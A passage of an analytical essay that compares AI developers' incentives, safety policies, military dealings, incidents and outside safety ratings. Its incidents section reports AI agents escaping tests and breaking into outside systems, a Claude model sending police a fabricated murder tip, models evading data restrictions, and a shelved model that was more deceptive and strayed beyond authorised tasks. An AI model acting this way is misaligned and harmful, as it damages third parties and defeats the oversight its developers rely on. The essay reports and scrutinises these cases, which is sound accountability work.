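Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation above it. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. When Turner objected to the Pentagon agreement, he could lobby managers or resign, but no outside trustee could overrule those managers. Google's advertising pays for much of DeepMind's work, so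 unlike its rivals, DeepMind doesn't have to impress new investors every year. If Alphabet's managers wanted a long delay, the company could afford it more easily than either rival.

### Safety staff and their careers

A company's payroll might show what it values. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson made a "rough estimate" of staffing at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). She concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. She compared spending on these roles to a rounding error beside the money spent on making models more powerful.

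Any such count depends on who qualifies as safety staff. It might leave out an engineer who isolates AI agents from the internet, though that engineer may prevent more accidents than a researcher with "safety" in their title. It might include a researcher working on human feedback, although that work also helps sell the product. Headcounts also leave out computing power and authority, and fifty people who can stop a launch are a better safeguard than 500 who can only write memos. Olson's estimate supports her claim of a large imbalance, but it doesn't show which companies are safer.

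Success in safety work is also hard to see. A product team can show that a better model brought in new customers, but a safety team that delays the model can't show that it prevented an accident. Ambitious employees therefore have a reason to prefer building products, unless managers reward good warnings, including some that turn out to be false alarms. Safety staff who hold equity also have a financial reason to hope that the launch goes ahead.

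### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Safety researchers outside the companies avoid most of these pressures but depend on very few donors. The largest has long been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

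Tallinn has defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that if AI advances quickly, his shares will gain value just when safety work needs more money. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI invests in it, and says he would consider a better policy. But he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest in Anthropic.

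Wei Dai, a computer engineer, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn says the worry about signalling approval made him hesitate too. Bias is the more serious worry for researchers who live on grants, because a donor's bias can affect what they study. A member of the safety community reported hearing complaints that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to campaign for policies that might hurt Anthropic. This is only hearsay, but better evidence would be hard to get, since researchers who censor themselves to please a donor are unlikely to say so.

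Not every donor who owns Anthropic shares is an ally of the company. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban the development of superintelligence. A ban would presumably make his shares worth much less.

The dependence may soon grow. At the offer price, the equity that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away is worth about $112 billion. If 1% of it went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion, more than five times what ten American philanthropies promised in 2023 to spend on AI's present harms. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. For groups that criticise the company, much of the money in their field could then come from its founders, and their budgets could fall when its share price does.

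People also move between the companies and the organisations that check them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving, who promoted larger language models at DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AI safety institute. Christiano served as an Anthropic trustee before he joined the US government's institute. Such moves bring evaluators expertise, but they also create social ties like those METR has disclosed, and changing who pays the evaluators would not remove those ties.

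### Ethics researchers' funders and rewards

AI ethics researchers mostly rely on university salaries and grants from general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which have little direct stake in whether Anthropic or OpenAI succeeds. But these foundations promote their own causes, including civil rights and workers' power, so a researcher who finds that an AI system discriminates has more to offer them than one who finds that it treats people fairly.

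Industry also funds AI ethics research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the professors at four leading universities who had written on AI ethics had received funding from large technology companies. A grant doesn't prove that a company influenced the results, and some researchers have refused such funding. After Gebru and Mitchell left Google, the main conference on fairness in AI suspended Google's sponsorship, and the scholar Luke Stark turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

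Ethics researchers employed by companies have had much less security. Google dismissed Mitchell two months after Gebru left, saying Mitchell had broken its rules on confidential files. Twitter cut its AI ethics team when Elon Musk took over in 2022. In early 2023, weeks after adding a chatbot to its search engine, Microsoft closed a team that had helped product designers apply its ethical principles, though it kept a separate office that wrote the rules. Safety teams have been cut too, and OpenAI broke up its team for controlling superintelligence in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Companies seem to cut people who slow down products, whichever camp they belong to.

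Outside the companies, public criticism can help a career. Bender and Hanna wrote a successful book arguing that AI is a con, while Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote one called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All four held these views long before they could sell books about them. But someone known for a bold claim risks their reputation by withdrawing it, and a critic who says the evidence is mixed gets fewer invitations. This may help explain why some ethics critics kept calling AI systems weak after the summer's attacks. It also gives prominent safety advocates a reason to be slow to accept good news.

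### Can bad news get out?

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to make this promise for life. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed weren't allowed to say they had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign this agreement. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their promises.

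Two months later, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses too. The co-founder said that this conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic was removing the clauses, and that it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. The co-founder also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. The Effective Altruism Forum critique disputes that they were unclear, citing former employees who said the agreements explicitly banned mentioning them. OpenAI's practice was harsher because it threatened pay that people had already earned, whereas Anthropic offered severance money in exchange for silence. In both cases, the public heard from former employees without knowing that some of them weren't free to criticise the company.

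California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only reports to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Coxon, who worked on pretraining and posted on X, would probably not have qualified. An employee who found that a hiring model discriminated would have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

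Anthropic's share offering adds a further protection for employees, because federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against those who report fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that it ran certain tests on every model and then skipped them, an employee could report this as possible securities fraud. Google's employees have the same protection. OpenAI's won't have all of it until the company goes public, though they can already report suspected fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

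Some employees decide in advance what would justify quitting. Before joining, the Anthropic employee who defended the trust wrote down some events that would be a reason to leave, and later added a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy and the abolition of the trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count salary or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. A private promise like this is easy to break, but making it means setting a standard before the money is at stake.

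People outside the companies who report bad news risk losing grants, access or friends, but rarely millions of dollars in shares. The companies' conflicts of interest are therefore much larger. They are also better documented, because companies have to file a prospectus when they offer shares to the public, while people who fund think tanks or write books don't have to file one.

| Group | Who pays | What earns money or standing | Who can dismiss whom | What happens to bad news |
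|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers, shareholders, and suppliers who also invest | Sales and better models, through the share price | The trust can remove four of seven directors; founders and employees can overrule the trust | Evaluators may publish some of it; staff have the protections of a listed company |
| OpenAI | Customers and private investors | Sales and better models, through the value of equity | The foundation can remove directors; staff helped reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023 | Departing staff no longer have to promise silence; legal protection is weaker than at a listed company |
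| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, largely from advertising | Research and products that help Google | Alphabet's managers can replace DeepMind's; Page and Brin can outvote other shareholders | Managers can ignore it; staff have the protections of a listed company |
| Safety researchers outside companies | A few donors, some with Anthropic shares; governments | Grants, influence and access to models | Donors can end grants, and companies can end access | Critics of a company may lose access or a donor's favour |
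| Ethics researchers outside companies | Universities, foundations and some industry grants | Publications, books and press attention | Universities can rarely dismiss tenured staff; funders can end grants | Criticism of companies often helps a career; good news about AI may not |

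## How the companies have behaved

Conflicts of interest indicate where a company is likely to fail the public, but judging whether it did requires looking at its conduct, especially when caution would have meant losing money, customers or its lead. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Its conduct was less consistent in one week of February 2026, when it withdrew its best-known safety promise but also refused terms that the Pentagon demanded.

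### Promises to pause

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, required certain safeguards to be ready before its models reached each new level of danger. If the safeguards fell behind, the policy "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

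The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on February 24, 2026, has two lists of safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out those on the first list whatever its competitors do. It recommends those on the second to the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Earlier versions | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
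| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy it | Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals can show that theirs are safe |
| Security strong enough to stop states stealing a model | Anthropic would need it at a higher level of capability | Anthropic recommends it to the industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic would have to make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No longer a threshold |
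| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus public safety goals |

The delay in the first row lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leading American companies are so closely matched that this rule would seldom delay a model by more than a few months.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could also relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In 2026, Anthropic switched from starting with strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals were lax, to starting with looser ones, which it will tighten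 if rivals are strict or far behind.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished only after better models had appeared. The company also said that the US government had done little about AI safety, and that no company could achieve the strictest security alone. Its main argument was that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was one reason for the change, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

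Anthropic dropped the threshold at a convenient time, when it was close to reaching it. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It dropped the threshold two weeks later. It didn't stop explaining itself, since it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, but it no longer had to make the case that the risks were acceptable.

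Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked "such a big game about safety". In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he also blames the companies for the race itself, saying they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic has supported some state laws, but this answers only part of his criticism. California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them rewrite those frameworks if they explain why.

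Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but admitted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund say Anthropic did nothing to correct that impression, but they still prefer the new version to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

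Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and said that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before keeping it became difficult. That is better than breaking it in secret, but the public can't rely on a promise that lasts only while it is easy to keep. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Some changes made it stricter, including one in April that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of risk reports.

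Other companies had moved in the same direction. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It had also promised a fifth of its computing power to its team working on how to control superintelligence, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

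### Models held back

OpenAI made the most visible sacrifice of the summer. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger for cyberattacks. It then paused some of its work on models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

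The contrast was smaller than it seemed. Anthropic disclosed on September 1 that it had also paused some training and some cybersecurity tests earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

A company may pause only because its model is more dangerous, so a pause doesn't prove that it is more cautious than its rivals. A pause can also serve the company's interests. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

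The following month OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay therefore probably lasted weeks, much like the delay to Anthropic's next training run.

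Mythos is Anthropic's clearest example of holding back a model. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it said the model was too powerful for a wide release to be secure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks for them, some for under $50 a run. Anthropic offered the model only to selected customers, giving up sales to everyone else.

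Limiting sales of Mythos protected outsiders from hackers, but it did not slow Anthropic's own work. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on the model that its staff used it heavily for programming and for generating data. The company was still using Mythos to speed up its research, which is the process Amodei now wants to slow. In June, Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

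### The Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement permitted a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

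This refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss on principle, because it was opposing a government that could also hurt the rest of its business. The refusal also brought in new customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that.

The refusal covered only two uses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's other "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists asked Amodei about his company's possible role, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. But a person who approves a long list of targets suggested by AI may be deciding very little.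 Anthropic also can't tell whether a customer has crossed its red lines if it can't find out how the customer uses its model.

The other leading developers also used to have stricter rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Google later signed the Pentagon agreement that Alex Turner resigned over. Anthropic therefore differs from its rivals in which uses it refuses, and it was willing to lose a contract over the difference. However, OpenAI took its place within hours, so the refusal may have affected who supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could do.

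### Who finds the incidents

About a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that a search of roughly 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests had found three cases in which its models broke into outside systems. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models didn't have to escape first, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

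In August, while gathering documents for METR, an outside investigator, Anthropic found records that its first search had missed. According to SecurityWeek, these revealed a fourth break-in, from January. The company had overlooked it for about seven months and found it only when it had to prepare material for the investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later described a new tool that blocks attempts to escape a test before the model can carry them out.

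In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, this time on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on July 18, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

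The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. But Anthropic didn't notify the police until October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they called "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that other Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on data that was for sale. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked.

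These reports make Anthropic look careless, and in some respects it was, but it had something to announce only because it searched its own records. Similarly, the alarming headline of Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), published in February, came from Anthropic's own risk report. Judging companies by their number of bad headlines therefore penalises those that disclose their problems.

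It is fairer to compare the companies by who found each incident and how soon the victim heard about it. Anthropic found the false tip itself, but very late. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it confirmed its agents' involvement in the RubyGems attack only after outsiders had traced the attack to them. On this evidence, Anthropic has been somewhat more forthcoming, but neither company reliably notices quickly when its agents harm someone.

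### Voters, children and authors

Mistakes in ordinary use get less attention than break-ins, but they can affect many more people. Before the November elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or out of date. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

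Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. That is a weak excuse, because the non-profit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website. Someone given the wrong registration deadline can lose their vote, even if the chatbot reliably refuses to help with weapons. The harm also depends on how many people use each chatbot. If ten times as many voters had asked ChatGPT as Claude, ChatGPT would have misled about three times as many people.

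Several developers improved their treatment of children only after outsiders exposed a problem. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Reuters also reported in August that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage after the reporters asked about it. Google, like OpenAI, faces claims that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide. Anthropic restricts its chatbot to adults, which was easier for a company that earns most of its money from businesses than it would have been for Character.AI.

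The companies differ more clearly on sexual deepfakes. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. xAI first limited most image generation to paying customers. It announced only later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations, that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Anthropic avoided this danger by not offering an image generator, so Google and OpenAI are a better comparison. Both offered one without a scandal on this scale.

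Anthropic's caution about catastrophe did not extend to copyright, where it behaved no better than its rivals. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues mention in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had accepted that training AI on books could be lawful, but not that Anthropic could build a library from more than seven million pirated copies. Meta and OpenAI have faced similar accusations of using pirated books.

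### Two outside ratings

Two regular indices compare the companies more systematically. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine developers from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded the companies in up to six areas each, and a company's overall score is its average across the areas. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F 0.

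The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures only what a company tells the public. It lists 100 kinds of information, such as where the training data came from or how much energy training used, and gives a company one point for each kind it discloses.

| Company | Safety Index, overall (2026) | Current harms | Existential safety | Transparency Index (2025) |
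|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 35 |
| Google DeepMind / Google | 2.01 | C | D | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | F | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | F | Not rated |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | C− | F | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 18 |

Anthropic ranks first among these companies on both indices, but its C+ is a modest grade. All nine companies did badly on existential safety, where a safety-focused company might expect to excel, and the panel called their efforts there "entirely inadequate".

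Anthropic leads the Safety Index, and its best grade is in information sharing, one of the six areas graded. Leaving that area out and averaging the letter grades for the other five reduces its lead over OpenAI only from about 0.45 points to 0.42. The lead could still partly reflect how much Anthropic publishes, because the panel had to rely on what companies disclosed in every area. The institute admits that it can't check most of their statements and often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure.

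The institute also has conflicts of interest. It campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement on the subject in October 2025. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute's co-founder Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic. The experts are independent, which reduces these problems, and they criticised Anthropic's retreat from the pause promise even though the company came first.

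The grades for current harms rely heavily on standard tests of models, which one reviewer called "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Anthropic has the best grade in this category, although Claude did worst on the later voting questions. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades leave out the summer's break-ins and OpenAI's pause.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and that part of the fall may be due to harder questions. But companies also cooperated less, and 30% of those approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Anthropic had submitted one in 2024 but didn't in 2025, so the researchers, Wan and colleagues, had to gather its information themselves. They found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably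 higher. Even so, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more.

IBM was the most transparent company, with 95 points. Writer and AI21 Labs, two other companies that sell mainly to businesses, came next. None of the three is a safety-focused company. Business customers may demand more documentation, and IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it has fewer secrets to protect. Its score suggests that frontier companies could publish much of what they keep private without ruining themselves. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

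### Which of the five tests separate the companies

The companies' records differ most clearly on catastrophic risk. The widest gap is between the three leading American developers and companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which have done much less to assess or control the dangers of their models. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller. Both have held back a model at some cost. Anthropic is rated higher, but its lead is small enough that one serious accident could reverse a reader's judgement of the two.

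A company's mission predicts much less about present harms. xAI stands out for handling sexual deepfakes worse than its larger American rivals, while Anthropic limits its chatbot to adults, agreed to a huge copyright settlement and had the worst result on voting questions. Someone who cares most about present harms would learn more from a company's products and customers than from its statements about extinction.

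Safety can also conflict with access. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models but fails on safety, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was dangerous. That restriction also concentrated power, because a private company decided which organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms counts in its favour on keeping power dispersed, since mass surveillance would strengthen a government against its own citizens, but the refusal doesn't reduce Anthropic's own power.

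Anthropic does best at giving outsiders information, which is one part of accountability. It has given METR lasting access and published unflattering findings about its own models. But outsiders still have little power to make it act on those findings. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any change to Anthropic's safety rules, and the board approves it. The board has to consult the trust, but doesn't need its consent.
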